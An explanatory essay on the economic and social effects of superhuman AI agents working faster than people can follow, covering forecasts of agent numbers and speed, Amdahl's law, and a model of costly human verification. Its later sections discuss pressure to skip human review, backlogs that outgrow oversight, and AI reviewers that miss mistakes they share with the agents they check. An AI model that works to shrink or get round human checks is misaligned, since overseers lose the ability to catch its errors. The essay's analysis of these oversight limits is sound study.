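# Superintelligent AI agents that judge and decide faster than people: economic and social consequences

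## What is claimed about machines that outpace human judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do many kinds of work, especially in software, faster than people can. Some forecasters and philosophers expect very large numbers of AI systems, more capable than any human expert, to produce work, judge it and make decisions too fast for any person to follow. If they are right, the effects would reach wages, markets, public decisions and matters of taste, such as which songs people hear.

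Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, expects "millions, and then billions, and then trillions" of broadly superhuman AIs that think and act at 100 times human speed or faster. To suggest how life beside them might feel if all goes well, he imagines an ordinary person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so that the five centuries feel like five years. *The Renaissance FOOM*, a later essay on the same theme, traces this account to an informal forum comment, which Dickens (2026) quotes at length in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*.

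At that rate, an eight-hour sleep lasts 33 days for everyone else, and a five-year parliament lasts eighteen days for the person. In the person's first year, which runs to 1620, Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February, and by the end of May the official religion has changed and changed back. Yet daily life is the same in December as it was in January, with candles, horses and letters. Much more changes in the fourth year, from 1820 to 1920. Railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in May and electric light in August, and the year ends with aeroplanes and the Great War.

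### Where the analogy is weak

Kokotajlo's story conveys well how it would feel to be slow, but it is an incomplete guide to how fast the world will change, because people living at ordinary speed made every change in it. Engineers built an engine, watched it fail and built another. Farmers waited for harvests. Parliament argued over the slave trade for nearly two decades before banning it. Five centuries seem to pass quickly to the slow observer, but the changes still took five centuries. Kokotajlo's forecast requires AIs to bring about a comparable amount of change in about five calendar years, while crops, clinical trials and court cases proceed at their own pace.

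How much the speed of AI thinking matters depends on what has limited progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on the rate at which civilisation develops. If so, thinking 100 times faster should bring change at something like 100 times the rate. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) uses almost the same comparison, with everything since 1500 happening in five years, but allows that change could be slower because physical experiments take time, many problems are messy, and institutions, regulation and adoption could all lag. Dickens concedes in a footnote that five years may be too short, because some kinds of progress cannot run in parallel, or too long, because the AIs would be smarter than people as well as faster.

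Kokotajlo's own chronology suggests that speed is not the whole explanation. The rest of the world moves 100 times faster than the observer in both the first year and the fourth, yet daily life does not change in the first. By 1820 there was more science to build on, more capital and a larger population. Supporters can fairly reply that AIs would start from the knowledge of the 2020s and that trillions of them would outnumber the people of any past century.

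The story also has only one slow person. Everyone else keeps up with events, so each railway has engineers who understand it, passengers who choose to ride on it and landowners who can object. In Kokotajlo's forecast, all of humanity is slow at once. That would make the loss of understanding worse than in the story. It might also hold back the change, since slow people would still own land, pass laws and buy things, at least at the start.

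In a reply to Dickens, the forum commenter titotal suggested that someone in 1965 would have found it very confusing that immensely powerful computers would one day fit in a pocket while human spaceflight got no further than the Moon. Faster progress may be a reasonable bet even when nobody can say which technologies it will produce.

### Agents and superintelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through software or machines with little direction along the way. A chatbot can tell a traveller when flights leave, while an agent given a budget and a date compares the flights, books one, and books another if the airline cancels.

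Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open what such an intellect is made of and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Agents need not be superintelligent, and machines often outpace people without superintelligence, as when a spam filter sorts mail faster than any reader could.

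Bostrom's 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At Kokotajlo's smaller factor of 100, a book that takes a person ten hours would take six minutes, and a four-year thesis would take about two weeks.

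A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a million agents that each read one scientific paper and pool what they find. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains why adding more minds is a poor substitute for faster thinking on some tasks. A person who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching for it find it only a little sooner than one person. Dividing up work also requires time for communication, and companies, governments and academic fields tend to move more slowly than their own members.

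A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at other work. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals. A dog would not understand a tenancy agreement even if it had a thousand years to study it.

Kokotajlo's picture combines the three forms of superintelligence: trillions of minds, a hundred times human speed, and ability beyond the human range. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is and moves among three conceptions of it, including the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension.

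If intelligence is a single quantity, a system with more of it should be a better judge of sonnets as well as a faster programmer, but if it is a bundle of abilities, each ability needs its own evidence. Some measurements suggest that it is a bundle. Researchers estimate a "time horizon" for AI systems, which is the number of hours of human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, written when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was a current model, reports that time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but it was very large for abilities that most office workers have together.

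### Output, judging and deciding

Suppose that overnight a record company's agents compose a million songs, rank them, and license the best to film studios. At three minutes a song, a person would need nearly six years of nonstop listening to hear them all. Three things have happened here, though people who argue about outpacing often treat them as one. The agents have produced more than anyone can take in, judged its quality faster than anyone could, and committed the company to deals before anyone there could take part.

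Each of these can happen without the others. The company might leave the million songs on a server, unranked and unlicensed, while an editor samples a few dozen and judges them herself. A festival might receive 5,000 songs, all by human composers, and use a model to rank them in a minute, though the jury still meets in the spring to choose the programme. Even with no glut of songs and no machine judging the music, an AI licensing agent might accept a studio's offer for a single song at three in the morning, while the person who wrote it and the person who picked it are asleep.

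In practice, automating one step tends to lead to automating the next. An editor with a million songs to choose from will want a machine to rank them, and a company that trusts the ranking has less reason to make the studios wait for Monday's meeting. The company can still stop at any step if it accepts the disadvantage, but whether it would then survive against its rivals depends more on the market than on the machines.

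The claim about output depends least on what the machines can do, because people had trouble absorbing their own output long before. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed to have measured this with four lists of significant advances. By that count, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of journals rose by about as much. The commenter argued that this happened because the scientific community cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, though one of them said they knew of no evidence that would decide between the explanations. The figures come from a forum thread and deserve little weight on their own. But if the commenter is even partly right, a millionfold increase in papers or songs would increase what people know or enjoy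 by much less than that.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay by a blogger who thinks people overestimate AI's near-term impact, predicts systems that match or beat people in speed and quality at nearly everything, including "judgement, taste, and style". It offers no separate argument for taste, and bases its case on the growing adaptability of AI, the money behind it and fifty years of progress in computing. Speed is much easier to establish than quality. A clock is enough to measure how quickly a model ranks songs, but judging whether it ranked them well requires a standard for what makes a song good.

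MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in rapid succession. People might still make those decisions, but with far too little time for each. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo worries that people would not make them at all. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he reasons, then about ten minds would decide almost everything. Copies of a model share its values, so a trillion agents could hold very few distinct opinions.

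### Verdicts, appreciation and deference

When the record company's model ranks song 412 first, it makes an aesthetic judgement about how good, beautiful or interesting the song is. Appreciation takes more than a correct judgement, because it means taking in a work and valuing it through one's own experience or understanding. A listener can appreciate even the song the model ranked last.

Suppose a couple choose a song for their wedding without hearing it because an AI model ranked it first. This is deference, which means adopting an adviser's verdict because of its source, without judging the matter oneself. Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own judgement and values, with real power to change course. The couple may well keep their autonomy, since they could have listened to the song and picked another. They have less of it if every song they ever come across reaches them through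 rankings that they can neither inspect nor refuse.

Machines could judge songs better than any critic without affecting how people appreciate music. People who defer to machines could gradually lose autonomy even if the machines judge badly.

### Forecasts, observations and values

Observations so far concern speed and output, mostly on tasks where someone can check the result. Kwa notes that when AIs succeed at a task, they usually finish much faster than humans. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports the same kind of strength in software engineering (SWE), with a time horizon on large, easily checked tasks around 20 times that on the standard set from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Songs can't be tested for quality the way programs can be tested for correctness, so these results bear only indirectly on taste.

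The trillions of agents, the hundredfold speed and the superiority in every field are forecasts, and forecasters revise them often. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, about three months after his previous estimate. He defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He also moved his median date for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half closer. His reasons came largely from coding, and included longer time horizons, an impressive new model and fast-growing sales of coding agents. His forecast for other kinds of expertise therefore relies heavily on evidence from coding, where work is unusually easy to check.

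Other claims in the argument are about value, and no benchmark can settle them. Some people think a good decision loses part of its worth when nobody affected by it helped make it. Others would gladly trade their own middling choices for excellent ones. Predictions and value judgements often appear in the same sentence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a talk printed in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that people can explore the future or retreat from the present, and that retreat forces them into reactivity or passivity. This combines a prediction that people who ignore AI will end up reacting to it with a judgement that this is a poor way to live, and a person could accept either without the other.

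The main camps disagree about how superhuman AI will change society and how people should respond. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) represents the forecasters of rapid change, who expect superhuman AI to have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* predicts a transformation at least as large but allows up to fifty years for it. Dickens and others want civilisation to stop building such systems until it knows how to make them safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse want institutions to prepare now for decisions that will come too fast later. Sceptics like titotal expect practical constraints that nobody can yet name to shape what AI achieves. Some critics would object even if change came as fast as the forecasters expect, because they believe the worth of art, or of self-government, lies partly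 in people doing it themselves.

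## How many agents there could be and how fast they could run

Kokotajlo's forecast multiplies the number of AI agents running at once by the speed at which each one thinks. A million agents that think at 100 times human speed do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million working human researchers. An agent can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person with a full-time job works about 2,000, so the million agents do the work of more than 400 million full-time researchers.

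A hundred million agents at ordinary human speed would do the same amount of thinking, but, as with Bostrom's collective superintelligence, more minds cannot always replace faster ones. If a problem needs ten years of continuous thought at human speed and every step depends on the one before, a fast agent finishes it in about five weeks, while any number of human-speed agents would still need ten years.

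Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and each new one depends on the earlier ones. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning 360,000 tokens long takes an hour. A million copies of the model can produce a million such chains in that hour, and the best of them will often be better than a single attempt, but each chain still takes the full hour.

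Most work combines steps that must happen in sequence with steps that people or machines can divide among themselves. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speedup from dividing the work. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence and *N* workers divide the rest, the job goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as with one worker. If 5% of the job must happen in sequence, a million workers are just under 20 times as fast as one, and a billion are hardly any faster than a million. Doubling every worker's speed, however, halves the time for the whole job.

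### The speed of a single agent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Models at the time were already close to that speed by Amodei's estimate, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about twenty. A person reading 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds for a 300-word page, so the model reads nearly 40 times faster. If the person takes 10 to 30 minutes to write the page, the model writes 30 to 90 times faster. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

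Besides reading and writing, an agent has to wait for programs to run and web pages to load, and many models write long private notes before they answer. An agent that writes 50 times faster than a person but needs ten times as many words for the same job finishes it only five times faster.

The economist Robin Hanson argued for much higher speeds in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of computer emulations of human brains, or "ems". A brain has a huge number of slow parts working at the same time, so a computer can speed up an em by giving each processor fewer parts to handle. Doubling an em's speed takes about twice the hardware, but the em also does twice as much thinking in an hour, so the cost of a given amount of thinking stays about the same. Hanson argued that this holds over a very wide range of speeds, which would give an employer with a deadline little reason to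 hire a slow em. He guessed that a typical em would run around a thousand times faster than a human.

Hanson's reasoning fits today's language models less well. To produce a token, a chip has to read the active part of the model from memory. If that part takes up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, no user can get more than about 80 tokens a second from it. Each pass through the memory can serve hundreds of users at once, so AI companies group users to spread the cost. A company that wants one very fast agent has to give up some of that sharing or split the model across more chips, which then lose time passing results to each other. The same hardware can therefore run many fairly fast agents or far fewer very fast ones, so multiplying the largest possible number of agents by the highest possible speed overstates its capacity.

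Long tasks can slow an agent further. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how long models take to start answering as the material they have to read gets longer, and its *AI scaling* summarises the results. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the wait grew with the square of the length, so ten times as much material meant about a hundred times the wait. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, the wait grew almost in proportion to the length, so better design can evidently remove some of this delay.

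Running agents faster can't remove the delay from distance. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and come back. For an agent at 100 times human speed, that is like waiting seven seconds, and for one of Hanson's typical ems, it is like waiting more than a minute. Very fast minds that need to talk to each other would have to run close together.

### A population that grows 25-fold a year

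*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that the computing power available for inference (running trained models) grows about 2.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the same computing power can run about ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability each year as it could the year before. Multiplying the two gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

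They also describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this number by dividing a 2,400% increase in AI effort (25-fold growth) by a 4% increase in human effort. Because it compares growth rates rather than amounts of research, it would be the same if the world had only a dozen AI researchers.

To illustrate the growth, they imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. The table shows how soon that population would outnumber people at 25-fold growth and at two slower rates from their scenarios.

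| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to pass 10 million human researchers | Time to pass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 2.6 months | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 12-fold | 3.3 months | 1.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 2.9 years | 7.0 years |

Even if the number of agents grew only fivefold a year, it would pass the human population within a decade, so the argument holds even if the estimated growth rate is much too high. It depends much more on the assumption that the first 100,000 systems are equivalent to 100,000 researchers. If they match experts only on short, well-defined tasks, they aren't equivalent, and adding more of them wouldn't change that.

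Figures from 2026 support the estimate for computing power. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that of all the AI chips in the world has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Both figures include chips that companies use for training and experiments, so the number of agents also depends on how companies divide their chips between those uses and running agents.

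The tenfold gain in efficiency is harder to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse based it mainly on prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, cost about $0.04. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can do research. The choice of test also matters a great deal. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so tenfold is a cautious estimate by that measure.

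By another measure it looks too high. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. More efficient use of computing power would then account for a factor of only about 1.8. The two measures are compatible if most of the fall in prices came from small models catching up with large ones rather than from running the same model more cheaply. In that case a company that needs only last year's abilities could increase its number of agents 25-fold or more, while one that always uses the strongest model would see closer to fivefold growth.

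Other evidence suggests that efficiency is improving faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They put the yearly gain from better training algorithms at threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates about sixfold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than many people expect.

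Not every such gain allows more agents to run, however. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning uses more computing power for each answer, so part of the improvement in ability comes from computing power that could have run more copies.

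### More words than people can read

If all 8 billion people read for an hour a day at 240 words a minute, they would read about 115 trillion words a day. This estimate is generous, since it includes babies and people who never learned to read.

In October 2025 Google reported that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. At the usual rate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 32 trillion words a day, more than a quarter of what humanity could read if everyone read for an hour a day. If Google's total then grew 4.6-fold in a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity to run agents is growing, it would have reached roughly 150 trillion words a day by late 2026.

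Processed tokens include input as well as output. When a lawyer asks for a one-paragraph summary of a 300-page contract, almost all the tokens are text that people had already written. Agents raise the count further by rereading the same files many times. Google did not say how much of its total was output. If output was one token in twenty, the systems wrote about 1.6 trillion words a day in 2025, or 1.4% of the 115 trillion that people could read, and some of that was code or private reasoning that nobody would want to read. If output grew 4.6-fold a year, it would pass 115 trillion words a day in the summer of 2028.

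### Energy, chips and experiments

Kokotajlo's trillions of agents would need an enormous amount of electricity at today's efficiency. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, or nearly 1.6 kilowatts per chip. If every agent needed its own chip, a trillion agents would use about 450 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Sharing chips would reduce this a great deal, and three more years of tenfold annual gains in efficiency would reduce it a thousandfold. Trillions of agents are therefore physically possible, but they depend on efficiency improving for years, because power stations alone could not supply them.

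Money and chips could run short sooner. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending quadruples each year. Three more years at that pace would bring it to more than $2.5 trillion a year, more than any company has ever spent on anything. Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to hit power limits within a decade, after growing about another 10,000-fold.

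Experiments cause a different kind of delay. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and four years of trials, researchers who think 100 times faster save almost all of the two years but none of the four, so the project goes about one and a half times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such delays will slow progress, but still think a century's worth of technology in a decade is more likely than not. Fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and with so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment very carefully and learn more from old data. This is a good answer for fields where theory or simulation can replace laboratory work, but a weaker one for medicine, where someone still has to find out what a drug does to patients over several years.

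An organisation can speed up much less than its individual workers do, as Anthropic's research shows. METR spent about eleven weeks at the company in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees, in informal polls, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research still has to wait for people to choose what to try and check the results, and for chips to run the experiments.

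### Patel and Erdil on timing

Forecasters who accept most of this evidence still disagree by a decade or more about when agents could match human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By October, Patel expected systems that match people at all kinds of thinking and "vastly outnumber humanity" in a couple of years, according to an interview quoted in HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). Patel's November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), sets out the reasons and predicts AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

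Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better and can use a method without knowing why it works. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6, for example, cannot do a video editor's job. The forecast therefore depends on AI first becoming very good at AI research and that research then producing systems with much broader abilities.

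Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that second step will come quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted two weeks after the essay, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that within three years there will be a feedback loop in which AIs keep improving AI without additional chips or new data from the world. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

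Whether such a loop would keep going depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a case in which the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain. If later gains keep shrinking, to 1.25-fold and then 1.125-fold, the total never reaches fivefold. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance. Based on past gains in software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even.

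Past gains may overstate what to expect, because human researchers made them while their supply of computing power was also growing quickly. If the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold in a year and the chips available for their experiments grow 2.5-fold, each researcher ends the year with a tenth as much computing power as at the start. Cleverer experiments might make up for that, but nobody has yet seen it happen on such a scale.

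METR's findings at Anthropic partly support Patel. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It also saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. But a tool that doubled the pace of research once and then accelerated it no further would have produced the same result so far. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits outsiders' ability to check the finding.

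The coming year should provide a better test. Kokotajlo told Erdil that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, much earlier than he forecast at the start of 2026. Erdil expects that in the same year AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry about as fast as a person.

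## What happens when fast work waits for a human check

Anthropic's research has sped up much less than its employees' individual tasks, partly because people still have to choose what to try and check the results. A human step is a part of a process that waits for a person to read, check, choose or approve something. Amdahl's law describes the limit on how much extra agents can speed up a job with sequential parts, and it also shows how much a single human step can slow the whole process.

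Suppose a software team takes 100 hours to change its product. Writing and testing the code takes 95 hours, and a colleague's review takes five. If agents do the writing and testing 100 times faster, that part takes 57 minutes. The review still takes five hours, so the change is ready in just under six hours, and the team works about 17 times as fast as before.

The human step corresponds to the sequential work in Amdahl's formula. If people take a share *h* of the original time and everything else runs *k* times faster, the job takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of its original time. The speedup therefore stays below 1/*h*, however fast the machines get.

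| People's share of the original time | Speedup if the rest runs 10x faster | 100x faster | 1,000x faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5.0x | 5x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 17x | 19.6x | 20x |
| 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 91x | 100x |

The same formula shows how little a company gains when AI speeds up only a small part of a job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) discusses AI that writes designs for computer chips. If writing a design takes a fifth of the total time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole process runs only 1.235 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it 1.25 times as fast.

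The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before. In practice, a reviewer can read the first half of a design while an agent writes the second half, which saves time that the formula counts as lost. But a faster agent may save no time at all. If the reviewers meet on Thursday, it doesn't matter whether the design is ready on Monday or Wednesday.

### Why companies want to shrink the human step

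Before the software team used agents, halving its five-hour review would have shortened a 100-hour job by only 2.5%. With agents, the review takes up 84% of the job's time. Halving it would now raise the team's speedup from 17-fold to 29-fold, while doubling the agents' speed would raise it only to 18-fold. If the team dropped the review, the change would be ready in 57 minutes.

The human check catches as many mistakes as before, but people are now far more tempted to skip it. Clark describes something similar at Anthropic, where one of the largest tasks is working out how people can get out of the agents' way, because people often slow them down.

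A company could also keep the human step as it is and use its agents to do more work instead of the same work faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to agents, treating human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the step that extra agents cannot shorten. It then points to Gustafson's law, which concerns how much more work extra processors can do in the same time. This approach works for some human steps, since a manager who writes instructions for ten agents may need hardly any longer to write them for a thousand. But checking takes longer as the amount of work grows. If each change takes five hours to review, a thousand changes take 5,000 hours.

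### A backlog with no upper limit

As long as work arrives faster than people check it, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose agents finish 60 changes a day and reviewers can check 50. The backlog grows by ten a day, so after 250 working days 2,500 changes are waiting, and the newest will wait 50 working days. If the agents had finished 120 a day, 17,500 changes would be waiting, and the newest would wait 350 working days, well over a year.

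Hiring reviewers helps only until the agents' output grows again. If output grows fivefold a year, a company with 10 reviewers needs 50 after one year and 250 after two.

Waits can grow long even when reviewers can check work faster than it arrives. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, work arrives at random and the length of a check varies. The average time from arrival to approval is one day divided by the number of additional checks the reviewers could do each day. If they can do 50 checks a day and an average of 40 changes arrive, approval takes a tenth of a day on average. With 49 arrivals it takes one day, and with 49.9 it takes ten.

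Real backlogs eventually stop growing because somebody slows the agents down, skims the work, checks only a sample, lets a machine do the checking or discards part of the backlog. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing the new volume with the same care would take more than 45 hours a day, so Anthropic must have done at least one of these things.

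Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It attributes this to Amdahl's law, by which the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Mathematicians had a similar backlog in 2026, when proofs arrived faster than people could understand them.

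### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model based on the shortage of human checking. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as people can. The model compares two costs for every task in the economy.

The cost to automate a task is the cost of having an agent do it. It is higher for complex tasks and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Automation saves money when this cost is lower than a person's wage.

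The cost to verify is the cost of having a person confirm that the work is correct and is what was wanted. In the model, it equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to appear, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may need years to find out that a company was a bad investment. Checking is affordable if it costs less than someone is willing to spend on it.

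Catalini and colleagues expect the number of tasks that agents can do cheaply to grow faster than the number that people can afford to check, because computing power grows much faster than human time and experience. One of their measures, the verifiable share, is the fraction of all tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. The other, the measurability gap, is the fraction cheap to automate minus the fraction affordable to verify.

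Take an economy with ten equally important tasks. Eight are cheap to automate, five are affordable to verify, and four are both.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 4 tasks | 4 tasks |
| Too expensive to automate | 1 task | 1 task |

The verifiable share is 0.4 and the measurability gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Yet for four of the ten tasks, or 0.4, agents can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it. The gap is smaller than 0.4 because it subtracts all five tasks that people can afford to check, including one that agents can't do cheaply, and being able to check that task doesn't make any agent's work safer.

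The gap and the unchecked share can differ by much more. If agents can cheaply do five of ten tasks and people can afford to check only the other five, the gap is zero even though people can't afford to check any of the agents' work. This is a weakness in the model, because Catalini and colleagues use the gap rather than the unchecked share to determine how far agents drift from what people want. When the gap is zero, their equation gives no drift.

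Whether companies would use agents for the four unchecked tasks depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose a company would save $1 million by skipping the checks, but expects the mistakes to cost it $200,000 and other people $2 million. If it isn't liable for the damage to others, it can expect to gain $800,000 by skipping the checks. If the law makes it pay for all the damage, it has a reason to spend more on checking or to not use agents for these tasks. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance.

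Their formula for the cost of checking also counts time spent waiting for an outcome as time spent working. They justify this by saying that an expert who approves a decision remains answerable for it until the outcome is known. But one expert can be answerable for a hundred decisions at once, as an insurer is for thousands of houses. The model therefore probably overstates the cost of checking work whose mistakes take years to appear, although it correctly assumes that nobody can know early on whether such work was good.

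### Where new checkers come from

An accountant learns to spot a suspicious set of books by preparing many ordinary ones. If agents prepare all the ordinary books, a company saves money this year but in fifteen years may have nobody who can check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

In the simplest version of the model, experience eventually settles at the amount of practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If agents take over 80% of the routine work and nothing replaces it as practice, experience eventually falls by 80%. At the same wages, checking then costs five times as much, so a check that used to cost $30 costs $150. If the budget for that check is $100, people can no longer afford to verify the task.

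Trainees could practise on simulated work instead, such as the accounts of invented companies with errors planted in them. Catalini and colleagues put a lot of hope in this, but they concede that agents can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly. Experienced checkers face a related problem, because companies can use the checkers' corrections to train the next generation of agents.

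Hiring at Anthropic supports only part of this account. Clark reports that very experienced people have become more valuable there, as the model predicts, but that the company also hires people early in their careers who grew up with language models. These recruits still get to learn on the job. It will take years to find out whether people who have always worked through agents become good at catching the agents' mistakes.

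### Letting AI check AI

A company with a long backlog will consider having a second AI system check the first. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of such a check falls towards zero as computing power grows, so almost every task soon looks affordable to verify. They call this an illusion, because two systems with similar designs and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its jobs. If a checker misses one in ten of those mistakes, whatever their kind, 1% of jobs still contain one after the check. If the checker shares most of the agent's misconceptions and misses nine in ten, 9% do, which is hardly better than having no check. Running the same checker five more times would not help much because it would overlook the same things again, yet the company's records would show that every job passed inspection.

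Catalini and colleagues assume that the errors overlap heavily, but they don't measure the overlap. Anthropic provides some evidence that AI checks can be useful. When it ran its automated reviewer on old code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But Anthropic says people wrote that code, so the test is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the company's code.

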